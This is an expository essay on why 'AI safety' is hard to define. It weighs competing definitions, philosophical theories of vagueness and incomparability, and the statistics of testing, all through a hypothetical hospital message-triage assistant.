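# Vagueness in the concept of AI safety, and the sociotechnical response

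## What it means to call an AI system safe

The term "AI safety" refers both to a property that people want artificial intelligence (AI) to have and to the research field that works towards it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the field to worries in the mid-2000s about what hypothetical machines with general intelligence might do to humanity. Since then, companies have put AI into cars, hospitals and financial trading, and the field has expanded to cover the damage that such products can do. Developers announce that their products are safe, regulators ask for proof, and critics deny it, but they do not always mean the same thing by "safe".

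An AI model is the trained software component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with the software, people, procedures and organisations through which it acts. A sociotechnical approach treats these parts as one system whose behaviour depends on how they interact. Much of the argument about safety arises because some people are talking about the model and others about the system.

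In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether safety is "marred by an underlying vagueness" that makes it hard to establish whether a system is safe. The phrase comes from *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021). Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology is an author of both papers. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz use "vagueness" to mean the lack of shared categories for judging whether a system's capabilities are safe. They argue that every AI system needs an agreed definition of what it would mean for that system to be safe. Existing proposals differ on whether safety lies in the technical design, the operating conditions or the experience of users.

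Philosophers usually mean something narrower by vagueness. Their standard case is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time, with no evident grain at which it stops being a heap. Dobbe and colleagues bring in the heap later in the same paper and treat the two problems as one, but the problems are separable. A committee can agree on all its categories and still meet a case on the edge of one, or agree on none of them without facing such a case.

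### Five reasons why a verdict can be unclear

In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives 1,000,000 messages a year from patients, and an AI assistant sorts them into "see now" and "can wait". One percent of the messages, or 10,000, are urgent, meaning that the patient needs a clinician the same day. A miss is an urgent message that the assistant marks "can wait". Overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety because a program that marked every message "can wait" would be right 99% of the time and still miss all 10,000 urgent messages.

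Is the assistant safe? People may hesitate over that, or quarrel over it, for quite different reasons.

The word "safe" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. Lin and colleagues use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. In their usage, a self-driving car can be safe in normal conditions but insecure because a hacker could take it over remotely. Someone who uses "safe" for both kinds of protection would call the same car unsafe, even while agreeing with them on all the facts.

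A word with a single meaning can still be vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose everyone at the hospital agrees that "safe" means unlikely to cause serious injury. An assistant that seriously injures someone once a century is then clearly safe, and one that does so every morning is clearly unsafe. At some rates in between, a competent speaker who knew all the facts would still hesitate. Philosophers dispute whether there is a hidden cut-off among those rates.

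Uncertainty about whether a system is safe can also come from not knowing the facts. If nobody reads the "can wait" pile, the hospital doesn't know whether the assistant misses 20 messages a year or 2,000, and it can't find out by defining "safe" more precisely.

People can also agree on what "safe" means and on the facts but disagree about values. Suppose the assistant gets most urgent patients a reply two hours sooner but misses 200 others. The managers accept this trade-off, but a patients' group rejects it because those 200 never agreed to be missed so that others could get quicker replies.

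The last reason is that safety depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water. The report came out of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The spill does little harm in a laboratory but can do a lot in the home of a person who needs assistance, so the question of whether the robot is safe is incomplete unless it names the setting.

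These problems need different solutions. Speakers can resolve an ambiguity by saying which sense they intend, and a hospital can fix its ignorance by reading the pile. A numerical threshold can settle borderline cases, though somewhat arbitrarily. None of these steps resolves the disagreement between the managers and the patients' group. Sorted this way, most of what Dobbe and colleagues call vagueness looks like ambiguity and conflict of values, with some dependence on context.

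They distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Normative uncertainty concerns features of the environment that an AI agent does not know and must learn in order to behave well. Normative indeterminacy is the lack of any prior standard or consensus by which to judge the system. More data reduces uncertainty but does not help where no standard exists yet.

### The main definitions

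William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) gave the classic statement of one view, that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Lowrance considered measuring risk a scientific task, but judging its acceptability only partly so. Current policy also uses this idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, and a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context".

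This view is realistic, because triage always carries some risk, with or without software, and tired receptionists miss urgent messages too. But it doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, the managers or the patients. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), from the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, adds that the thresholds must reflect the harms specific to each sector, and that systems are rarely safe in the abstract.

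System safety engineering, the discipline that manages hazards in complex and software-heavy systems, starts from the outcomes to be avoided. Nancy Leveson, whose textbooks did much to shape the discipline, defines safety as freedom from accidents, meaning losses. A loss is an outcome that those concerned want to avoid, such as a death or a wrongly refused benefit. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are unfavourable. In the hospital, the death of a patient is a loss, and an urgent message that lies unread past the point where treatment helps is a hazard. Taken literally, the definition is very strict, since almost nothing is wholly free from losses. In practice, engineers rate each hazard by severity and likelihood and decide which to eliminate and which to accept, so they still have to judge what risk is acceptable. Unlike Lowrance's definition,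 however, Leveson's directs attention to what ultimately happens to people.

Advocates of the sociotechnical approach refuse to call a model safe or unsafe on its own. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on Leveson to argue that safety belongs only to the whole system in its environment. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently a component does what its makers specified, and engineers can study it in the model alone. Dobbe holds that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition can help someone persecute a group because it is accurate. Weather models in aviation make wrong predictions, but flights stay safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, makes the related technical point that even a well-aligned model can be part of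 unsafe behaviour that arises from its tools, its memory or the loop of steps in which it runs.

A narrower definition concerns what the software produces. Dobbe quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which defined safety as the property of "avoiding harmful outputs" and gave dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions as examples. He objected that this centres on the model's outputs, though he granted that "nefarious use" already points beyond them. The 2026 edition instead defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or through malfunction. Replacing outputs with the likelihood of harm meets much of his objection, but not all of it, because the 2026 glossary still describes an AI system as models combined with "other components, such as a chat interface", and the nurse who reads the screen is not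 obviously one of those components. The new definition also conflicts with that of Lin and colleagues, who would class most malicious misuse as a security problem.

Other definitions tie safety to human values. In their lexicon, Dobbe and colleagues record the field's working definition of AI safety as the study of how to build systems aligned with the structure of human values, particularly those of the people the system should serve. They criticise this definition for assuming that a settled structure of values exists for a machine to learn. The networking company Cisco (2025) has a broader definition, which requires AI systems to behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". This covers nearly everything one could want from software. A harmless program would count as unsafe if nobody could explain how it worked, so a hospital would learn very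 little about the danger to its patients from hearing that a program was unsafe.

*Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that safety has no one concise definition and, rather than choose one, sorts the meanings raised at the NSF workshop into three groups. The first concerns the states of the system, such as that a car never exceeds the speed limit, a small helicopter never hits the ceiling, or, more abstractly, "bad things do not happen". The second concerns adversaries, and here a safe system is one that withstands hostile inputs. The third concerns people, since participants observed that a system may pass every other test and still seem unsafe to its users. They would also call a model unsafe if it reaches a correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

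That last group is the least clearly defined. People can feel unsafe when they are not, as nervous flyers do, or feel safe when they are in danger, as confident drunk drivers do. A right answer for a wrong reason is a better-founded concern, because the same reason may give a wrong answer for the next patient. Suppose the hospital's model has learned to treat short messages as urgent. It may do well for a year and then fail to flag a long, careful description of a stroke.

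### Which harms the field should cover

All these definitions refer to harm, loss or risk, but they leave open which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) address that question for the research field rather than for single systems. They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The field then includes work on bias, privacy and surveillance as well as work on large-scale terrorism. Of the two rival views they consider, the Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

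They judge the three conceptions by how well each serves the concept's purposes, which are to explain why the field's typical projects belong together and to help reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly, they argue, because most technical work in it consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. It also separates harms that share a cause. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text their developers trained them on.

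They argue that the Engineering Conception faces a dilemma. If it means only that AI safety, like safety engineering, tries to prevent harm, then it is the same as the Safety Conception. If it means that only work using engineering methods counts as AI safety, then it excludes work such as theoretical arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, conceptual work on alignment, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. They add that autonomous AI agents pose harms with no analogue in traditional safety engineering, and that a developer could profess commitment to safety while ignoring everything that engineers do not study.

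The dilemma works against a rule about who belongs to the field, but less well against the engineers themselves, whose discipline is broader than it suggests. In the passage Dobbe quotes, Leveson includes political processes, the attitudes of managers, certification and public sentiment in system safety, so a licensing scheme would fit within it. The arguments about power-seeking do fall outside it. But a person can reject the Engineering Conception as a view of who belongs to the field and still agree with the engineers that a hospital's assistant is safe only if it is free from losses.

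Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is also weaker than it looks. They imagine a community that ranks research only by its expected contribution to reducing harm, and conclude that it would reduce harm better than communities that also restrict the topic or method. That is true almost by definition. But real funders cannot observe expected harm reduction, and specialists with a narrow brief sometimes find what generalists miss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority, saying that work on them would still come first wherever it deserved to. That is a fair reply, provided someone can tell when the work deserves priority.

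They also face the charge that their conception is so broad that it is meaningless. They answer that plenty of research on AI and ethics falls outside it, such as work on the legitimacy of power, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed. They add in a footnote that AI safety research takes for granted that a given outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it occurs, and that work challenging those assumptions is often not AI safety. In the hospital example, if most of the misses fall on patients who write in a second language, research to reduce those misses is AI safety on their account. But if the total number of misses is very low, whether the unequal share is a harm in its own right is largely a question for other disciplines, even though the answer may affect whether the system is judged safe.

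### Meeting a requirement and being safe

Some definitions base safety on whether a system does what its designers wanted. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) begins its definition with systems that "function as intended throughout their entire lifecycle", then adds the prevention of harm. Khlaaf had already criticized this way of thinking in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023).

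She separates two kinds of engineering requirement. A system requirement is something the system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or need. In her example, an automated car must position itself in the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do. For instance, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts across traffic to reach its lane in time has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement.

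Khlaaf concludes that alignment with human values is a kind of system requirement, since intentions and needs are themselves human values. Safety starts from the harm that a system may do to others, even while meeting its specification perfectly. She writes that equating the two lets developers abdicate responsibility for safety. An obvious reply is that decent values include not hurting people, so a fully aligned car would not cut across the traffic. Khlaaf answers that, however well-meant the specification, someone still has to look for what will go wrong, because complex systems harm people in ways that nobody intended or foresaw. This is a persuasive reason not to accept alignment as evidence of safety, but it does not quite show that the two are separate properties.

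This calls for two checks, which engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that both the specification and the system serve the real need in the real setting. Mehrotra and colleagues, who follow the quality standard ISO 9001, distinguish the two by the evidence required. Verification confirms that the specified properties are present, and validation must confirm this under the conditions of real use. The hospital might specify that the assistant must mark at least 98% of urgent messages "see now". A test on old messages with known answers can help verify that. Validation would also examine whether patients then get help in time, which depends on staff, working hours and queues that the specification does not cover.

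### Two definitions, opposite verdicts

Suppose the assistant just meets that specification, marking 9,800 of the 10,000 urgent messages "see now" and missing 200. Nurses read every "can wait" message within four hours of arrival and pull out the urgent ones, so all 200 patients still see a clinician the same day.

The assistant is unsafe under the 2025 definition, which requires avoiding harmful outputs. It marks nearly four urgent messages a week "can wait", and each of these is clearly a harmful output. The arrangement is safe under the system safety definition, because the nurses read the messages and so prevent a miss from harming a patient. If the hospital stops this reading to save money, the arrangement becomes unsafe, even though the software is unchanged.

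The definitions can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose the developers retune the model until it misses no urgent messages, and it now marks 300,000 messages a year "see now", of which only 10,000 are urgent. That is about 820 a day, and the clinicians can answer 400. After a week, some 2,900 messages are waiting, which is more than seven days' work, and a patient with an urgent problem joins the back of the queue. People will die in that queue, but the assistant still passes the test of harmful outputs because it has not told any urgent patient to wait.

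No single one of the 290,000 needless alarms hurts anybody. The damage comes from their number combined with the clinicians' limit of 400 a day. That limit is not an output, so a defender of the outputs definition could not explain the damage just by calling the alarms harmful outputs. The 2026 edition's wording, "unlikely to cause harm", leads to the same verdicts as the engineers' definition in both hospitals, provided the reader counts the nurses and the queue as part of the system.

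Neither hospital is a borderline case. Two people who know all the same facts can still disagree about the hospitals, and may find that they were only using different definitions. If they keep arguing after that, they are arguing about which definition a hospital ought to use.

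## Borderline cases of safety and what theories of vagueness say about them

Vagueness in the narrow sense, meaning the existence of borderline cases, was only one of the five reasons why a verdict on the hospital's assistant might be unclear. To isolate its effect, suppose the other four are absent. Everyone agrees that "safe" means unlikely to cause serious harm, and everyone has this one hospital in mind. Nobody rereads the "can wait" pile in time to help, but a yearly audit finds every miss, so the facts are known. The managers and the patients' group weigh harms the same way. The miss rate is the share of the year's 10,000 urgent messages that the assistant misses, so a rate of 0.01% means one patient a year.

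These people are well informed and agree with one another, but they can still reason their way to an absurd conclusion. They agree that an assistant with a miss rate of 0.02%, or two patients a year, is safe. They also agree that missing one more patient a year can't make a safe assistant unsafe. So if 0.02% is safe, 0.03% is safe too, and so is 0.04%. After 998 such steps they reach 10%, and must conclude that an assistant that misses 1,000 urgent patients a year is safe.

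Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. It has a starting premise (0.02% is safe) and a step premise (for any rate, if an assistant with that rate is safe, so is one whose rate is 0.01 percentage points higher). It then applies a basic rule of logic, from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", 998 times. Rejecting the starting premise doesn't help much, because the argument can begin again from zero misses. The obvious alternative is to reject the step premise, but that seems to mean that at some exact rate one more missed patient makes a safe assistant unsafe, and philosophers disagree about what to make of that.

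### A cut-off that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that "safe" has a sharp cut-off, say at 0.23%. The step premise fails there, because 23 misses a year is safe and 24 is not. On their view, people hesitate over borderline cases because they don't know where the cut-off is. The view is attractive because it preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but it requires believing that such a cut-off exists.

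Wright (1995) wrote in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must make it credible that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why nobody can locate one, or even has a clear idea of what locating one would involve. He thought the view would be very competitive if they did both well, since its rivals were technically cumbersome and none was satisfactory.

Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, explains our ignorance of the cut-off by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, counts this explanation as a point in the theory's favour. Someone who glances round a stadium and says "20,000 people" may be exactly right, but doesn't know it, because they would have said the same if there had been 20,001. Williamson applies this to words. What "safe" means depends on how a great many speakers use it. If a few of them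 had used it slightly differently, the cut-off would have fallen at 0.24%, and nobody would have noticed. A person who says the cut-off is 0.23% is therefore right only by luck.

The hospital's managers already know the exact miss rate, so further tests of the assistant would not help them find the boundary between safe and unsafe. A survey of speakers could not locate it either, because no survey is detailed enough to show where the whole pattern of use of the word "safe" puts that boundary.

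Critics have attacked this explanation. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles do not govern all inexact knowledge, because Williamson's argument for them fails where the relevant quantity stays the same across all the nearby possibilities. *Williamson's master argument on vagueness* (2004) goes further and argues that his principles undermine one of his own premises. If the critics are right, epistemicists lose their explanation of why we cannot know where the line is, and they still have no way to find it.

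Hesitation may not be a sign of ignorance. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a person who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full and is asked whether it is "pretty full". An honest and helpful person might say neither yes nor no, and need not be missing any fact. Likewise, a nurse might shrug when a visitor asks if the assistant is safe, even though she knows that it misses 20 patients a year and could give the visitor that number.

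### Many acceptable cut-offs

Kit Fine gave the classic statement of supervaluationism in 1975. The theory starts from the idea that speakers never settled where "safe" stops applying, so several cut-offs fit their usage equally well. Each cut-off is a precisification, an admissible way of making the word exact. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, calls supervaluationism the most widely held theory of vagueness and gives its central rule: a statement containing a vague word is true if every precisification makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise neither.

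Suppose the hospital's cut-off, the highest rate that still counts as safe, could acceptably be set anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. An assistant with a rate of 0.02% is below every acceptable cut-off, so it is true that the assistant is safe. An assistant with a rate of 1% is above every one, so it is false that the assistant is safe. An assistant with a rate of 0.2% is safe on a cut-off of 0.3% but unsafe on a cut-off of 0.1%, so it is neither true nor false that the assistant is safe.

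The sorites then fails, because some step in the argument crosses whichever cut-off one picks. The step premise is false on every cut-off and therefore false. But which step fails depends on the cut-off. Going from 5 misses to 6 crosses the line only if the cut-off is 0.05%, and going from 20 to 21 crosses it only if the cut-off is 0.20%. So it is true that there is a last safe rate, but it is not true of any particular rate that it is the last. Broome compares this to the statement that a thing is either F or not F, which is true on every sharpening even when neither half is true on every sharpening.

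Many people find this hard to accept, but the theory usefully preserves connections that hold on every acceptable cut-off, such as "if an assistant that misses 30 patients is safe, so is one that misses 20". Broome builds on these connections by proposing that one statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on some more. Every cut-off that passes the assistant with 30 misses also passes the one with 20, and cut-offs from 0.20% to 0.29% pass only the one with 20. It is therefore truer that the 20-miss assistant is safe, although neither verdict is simply true.

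Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "It is safe" might be wholly true at 5 misses and wholly false at 50, losing one forty-fifth of its truth with each additional miss. Each step of the sorites is then almost true, and the small losses add up. At the midpoint, however, "it is safe and it is not safe" is half true on the usual rules. Supervaluationists count it as false, which seems right.

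### Unsettled worlds and disagreeing communities

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams, think that the indeterminacy can lie in the world and not only in our words. Ruth Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, illustrates the idea with a water droplet at the edge of a cloud. There are several complete and fully precise ways for the world to be. The droplet is part of the cloud in some of them but not in others, and it is indeterminate which of them is the actual world. This view treats the sorites much as Fine does. Each of these worlds has a cut-off, so the step premise fails in all of them, though at different places.

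Chang calls this kind of vagueness highly controversial, and it fits the hospital case badly. A miss rate is a count, so once everybody has fixed what "safe" means, it is hard to see what about the assistant could remain unsettled. The view fits other parts of the case better, such as whether a day's delay helped cause the death of a patient who had three serious illnesses.

Dobbe and colleagues use a looser notion they call semantic indeterminism, the view that we can determine what a concept means only as far as the members of a community agree on it. The Persians, the Romans and each Greek city might confidently draw the line for "heap" at a different number of grains, even while agreeing on the facts about the sand.

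That may well be how words work, but it doesn't explain borderline cases. If the Romans draw their line at 40 grains and the Persians at 60, neither has borderline heaps, and the word is ambiguous between two languages. Vagueness persists within a single community even when its members agree as fully as speakers ever do. If the hospital's emergency department said 0.1% and its dermatologists said 1%, they would need to find out that they were using different standards, whereas the people in the sorites share one standard and still can't settle the borderline cases.

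### Borderline cases of being borderline

If the supervaluationist's acceptable cut-offs start at exactly 0.05%, then an assistant with 5 misses is definitely safe and one with 6 is undecided, so a single patient again makes the difference. The sorites argument also works as well on "definitely safe" as it did on "safe", since surely one more missed patient a year can't separate a definite case from a doubtful one.

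Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, the existence of borderline cases of borderline cases. A supervaluationist can reply that "acceptable" is vague too, so the lowest acceptable cut-off might be 0.04% or 0.06%. But the range of possible limits would then need its own limits, and this series either never ends or stops at a line that looks as arbitrary as the first. A hospital committee that acknowledged the grey area by creating an amber zone from 0.05% to 0.5% would have two disputed lines instead of one.

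Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness more easily. Williamson says that his explanation predicts it. If knowing that an assistant is safe requires a margin for error, then knowing that one knows it requires a further margin. People therefore can't tell exactly where the line between safe and unsafe is, or exactly where their own ignorance begins.

### Two assistants that are hard to compare

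A committee that can't agree on what counts as "safe" can often use "safer" instead, because, as Chang points out, "long" can be vague when "longer than" is not. If two assistants differ only in how many patients they miss, the one that misses 20 is safer than the one that misses 21, but products usually differ in more than one way.

Suppose the hospital can choose between two AI systems, Alder and Birch. Each year, Alder misses 20 urgent patients and exposes 300 private records, while Birch misses 60 patients and exposes 5 records. Someone who has thought hard about which is better for the patients may conclude that neither is.

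The small-improvement argument is meant to block the inference that Alder and Birch are equally good. Suppose the makers of Alder improve it so that it misses 19 patients instead of 20. The new version is certainly better than the old one. If the old one had been exactly as good as Birch, the new one would be better than Birch. But the person who couldn't choose before still can't, and doesn't seem to be making a mistake. So Alder is not better than Birch, not worse, and not equally good.

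Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such things can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her examples are Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity, and careers in accounting and skydiving. Her argument relies on a chain of small changes. A version of Alder that missed 60 patients and exposed 300 records would be plainly worse than Birch, which misses the same number of patients and exposes far fewer records, so the two would be comparable. Suppose this version were then improved by one patient at a time. If a change that small cannot make two comparable things incomparable, then after 40 changes the ordinary Alder is also comparable with Birch. Since it is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Birch, the two must be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls being on a par. A choice between things on a par is a hard choice.

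Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this looks like a sorites. If "is comparable with" is vague, Chang's argument is no more trustworthy than the one that concluded that 1,000 misses are safe. Chang answers that being comparable just consists in being better, worse, equal or on a par, and she doesn't see how it could be vague unless one of those relations were vague. She also limits her principle about small changes to certain cases, including that of Mozart and Michelangelo. This limit makes the argument less vulnerable, but it leaves readers who lack the intuition about those cases with little reason to accept it.

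### Broome's alternative

John Broome thinks there is no need for a fourth relation, because "better than" is vague. The vagueness comes from the weights. Suppose an urgent miss counts as much as some number of exposed records, and every number from 5 to 10 is acceptable. At 5, Alder scores 400 units of harm (20 × 5 + 300) and Birch scores 305 (60 × 5 + 5), so Birch is better. At 10, Alder scores 500 and Birch scores 605, so Alder is better. It is therefore neither true nor false that Alder is better.

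The improved Alder, with its 19 misses, scores 395 at a weight of 5, which is still worse than Birch. At a weight of 10 it is still better. The small improvement has moved the break-even weight only from about 7.4 to about 7.2, so the verdict is as undecided as before. This pattern was supposed to show that neither product is better and that they are not equal, but at every weight from 5 to 10, one product is better or they tie. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the more general point that this kind of argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than".

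Broome also argues that vagueness rules out the other views. He asks us to line up versions of one option from best to worst and compare each with a fixed alternative. His examples are a secure career at various salaries against an adventurous one, and the profits from clearing a rainforest against preserving it. For the hospital, the line would run from an Alder that misses nobody to one that misses 60, with Birch as the fixed alternative. On Chang's view, there would be a stretch in the middle where it is false that either is better, and the edges of that stretch are presumably vague.

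Broome argues that the edges can't be vague. Take a version of Alder near the upper edge. It is false that Birch is better than this version, but if the edge is vague, it is not false that this version is better than Birch. That gives this version a clear advantage, which is enough to make it better. Broome supports this "collapsing principle" with a story in which each new suburb of Canberra is named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, nobody would hesitate to name the suburb after Exe. So a middle stretch in which neither option is better must have perfectly sharp edges, and in the hospital example a single patient would mark each one. Broome thinks it far more plausible that the whole stretch is vague.

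The principle has drawn counterexamples, and one critic argues that it is either empty or contradictory. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a formal model of value that still allows incommensurable options, so vagueness and incommensurability may coexist. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends Broome's conclusion without using the principle. Broome admits that his own view also needs a sharp boundary, between versions for which "this is better" is true and versions for which it is not true. He says he finds such a boundary hard to believe in but prefers it as the lesser evil.

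Chang replies that if it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, anyone can settle the matter by decree, and nothing of interest is left over. But when it is hard to say whether investment banking or interior design would be the better career, decreeing that banking is better does not settle the question. She calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". Her opponents say that this remainder is only unease about high stakes. Chang answers with the example of a schoolteacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little is at stake, but stipulating an answer still doesn't settle the question.

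The other reply concerns changes of mind. A person may reasonably choose design over banking and later leave design for the same banking job they turned down, without the bonus. They end up with a worse job than they could have had. Broome holds that the person must have gone wrong somewhere. Chang thinks that part of the purpose of hard choices is to let people change direction in ways that leave them worse off.

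This is more appealing for a person with one life to lead than for a hospital. Suppose the hospital turns down Alder for Birch, and a year later replaces Birch with an inferior Alder that misses 21 patients. The options were on a par each time. Yet one more patient a year goes without help than if the hospital had bought the ordinary Alder, and it would be strange to justify this to that patient by saying that institutions need room to reinvent themselves. The point about remainders applies better to hospitals. If the managers declare a missed emergency equal to ten exposed records, they have a way to choose, but they haven't shown that ten is right.

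### Pairing theories of vagueness with kinds of feedback

Dobbe and colleagues use three positions on vagueness to sort existing approaches to AI safety. They match each position with a standard for judging systems and the kind of feedback its followers favour.

| Position on vagueness | Feedback its followers favour | Standard for judging systems |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Preference learning | Metanormativism |
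| Ontic incomparabilism | Refusal | Value pluralism |
| Semantic indeterminism | Equitable outcomes | Fuzziness |

Metanormativism holds that we are unsure of the criteria for rational choice because we lack information, and that we need further norms for acting under that doubt. Preference learning infers what people want from what they choose. Value pluralism, as used here, denies that any scheme could rank all human values. Refusal is the outright rejection of a system's specification, and one example is a comparison of facial recognition to plutonium. Fuzziness covers terms like "somewhat young", whose shades of meaning a community regulates for itself. It is linked to research that measures whether a system treats groups fairly across race, gender and class.

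The match between epistemicism and preference learning depends on an inference that Williamson rejects. Dobbe and colleagues say that epistemicists believe in a hidden boundary, and infer that "acquiring more information may help reveal where the boundary actually is". But a boundary can exist without being discoverable, and Williamson holds that this one can't be discovered. They add that information may help show where the boundary "could be drawn", which is more defensible, but drawing a boundary means choosing one rather than finding one that already exists. The match still has some basis, because some epistemicists apply their view to "better than" and hold that people who see two options as incomparable are only ignorant of how they rank. These epistemicists might well want more data about preferences, though not in the hope of finding the exact cut-off.

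Incomparabilism fits oddly in a list of theories of vagueness because it is a view about values. It holds that some options cannot be ranked against each other. In support of it, Dobbe and colleagues say that even complete knowledge of the universe would not tell us whether a pile becomes a heap at one number of grains or the next. A supervaluationist would agree, but would attribute this to the word "heap". Incomparability also does not justify refusing a technology, because if having it and not having it were incomparable, there would be no more reason to refuse than to accept. Someone who compares facial recognition to plutonium is ranking these options, since they think having it is clearly worse than not having it.

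The link between semantic indeterminism and equitable outcomes is even weaker. If most of the missed patients write in a second language, a person can object to that under any theory of vagueness, or without one. Dobbe and colleagues concede part of this when they say that semantic indeterminism would also have to accommodate preference learning and refusal.

The table's history suggests that its pairings are loose. A 2019 draft by Dobbe and colleagues quoted Mark Zuckerberg's bet that a mathematical law underlies human relationships to illustrate semantic indeterminacy, but the published paper uses the same quotation to illustrate epistemicism. The draft also credits Chang with the three "approaches to vagueness". In her work, however, ignorance, incomparability and vagueness are rival explanations of why some comparisons are hard, and she rejects all three in favour of parity. The table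 seems to have turned these rival explanations into kinds of vagueness. Dobbe and colleagues then adopt parity as well, but reinterpret it for groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They acknowledge this change, but it is a large one. For Chang, a person facing a hard choice can create a reason by committing to one of the options, but it is unclear how a manager's commitment could create a reason for a patient.

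None of this undermines their practical observations, which don't depend on the philosophy. Designers learn little from watching behaviour when the behaviour is sparse, or when watching it would amount to surveillance. Refusing a system leaves open what to build in its place. They call the link between epistemicism and metanormativism only a "powerful affinity", and the whole table is best read as a description of which ideas tend to occur together, not of which follow from which.

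### What a stipulated threshold settles

A hospital administrator may doubt that these theories matter in practice. Vague words have clear cases, and an assistant that misses 1,000 urgent patients is unsafe on every theory discussed here. The hospital can choose a cutoff for the cases in between. Legislators do this with speed limits and the voting age, and AI developers do it when they set risk thresholds. A voting age of 18 is workable even though nobody thinks people acquire political judgement on their eighteenth birthday.

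This is largely right, and it shows that vagueness in the strict sense cannot be why AI safety is so hard to establish. If the hospital defines "safe" as a miss rate of at most 0.2%, the sorites stops at 20 patients, and no fact about the English word "safe" can prove the hospital wrong.

The choice of number is arbitrary as a matter of language, but it matters to patients, because the lowest and highest acceptable cut-offs differ by 45 patients a year. Chang allows that considerations from outside the comparison, such as a prize or a convention, can give people reasons to resolve a vague case one way rather than another. Such reasons are rare for "bald" but nearly always exist for "safe", because calling a product safe decides whether it goes into use and who answers for the deaths. The hospital settles the linguistic question when it announces its figure, but whether patients should accept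 20 misses a year remains open. Chang's test for a remainder would therefore group that question with the careers example rather than with Jason Statham's hair.

A precise number can also depend on a vague term. The miss rate counts urgent messages, and clinicians will disagree about which patients need to be seen the same day. Suppose the assistant marks 50 messages "can wait" that at least one clinician calls urgent, and every clinician calls 20 of these urgent. The miss rate is 0.5% if all 50 count and about 0.2% if only those 20 do. The hospital could then meet its threshold by changing who decides what is urgent, without any benefit to patients.

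## What tests and formal proofs can show about safety

Suppose the hospital has defined "safe" to mean that the assistant misses fewer than 0.1% of urgent messages, or fewer than 10 a year, and the clinicians have agreed on a written rule for what counts as urgent. The hospital still has to find out whether the assistant meets this standard. It can test the assistant on a sample of messages, or try to prove something about every message the assistant will ever receive.

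### How long a clean test has to be

The simplest test is to run the assistant on urgent messages and count the misses. If it misses each message independently with probability p, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. At a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, which is just too high, it would get through 100 urgent messages without a miss about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is almost no evidence of safety.

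The hospital needs a run so long that an unsafe assistant would rarely get through it. By the usual convention in statistics, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so the requirement is (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the exact formula gives 2,995 and 3/p gives 3,000.

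Only 1% of the hospital's messages are urgent, and nobody knows which ones until a clinician has read them. To find 3,000 urgent messages, clinicians have to read about 300,000, which is nearly four months' traffic and takes 5,000 hours at a minute each.

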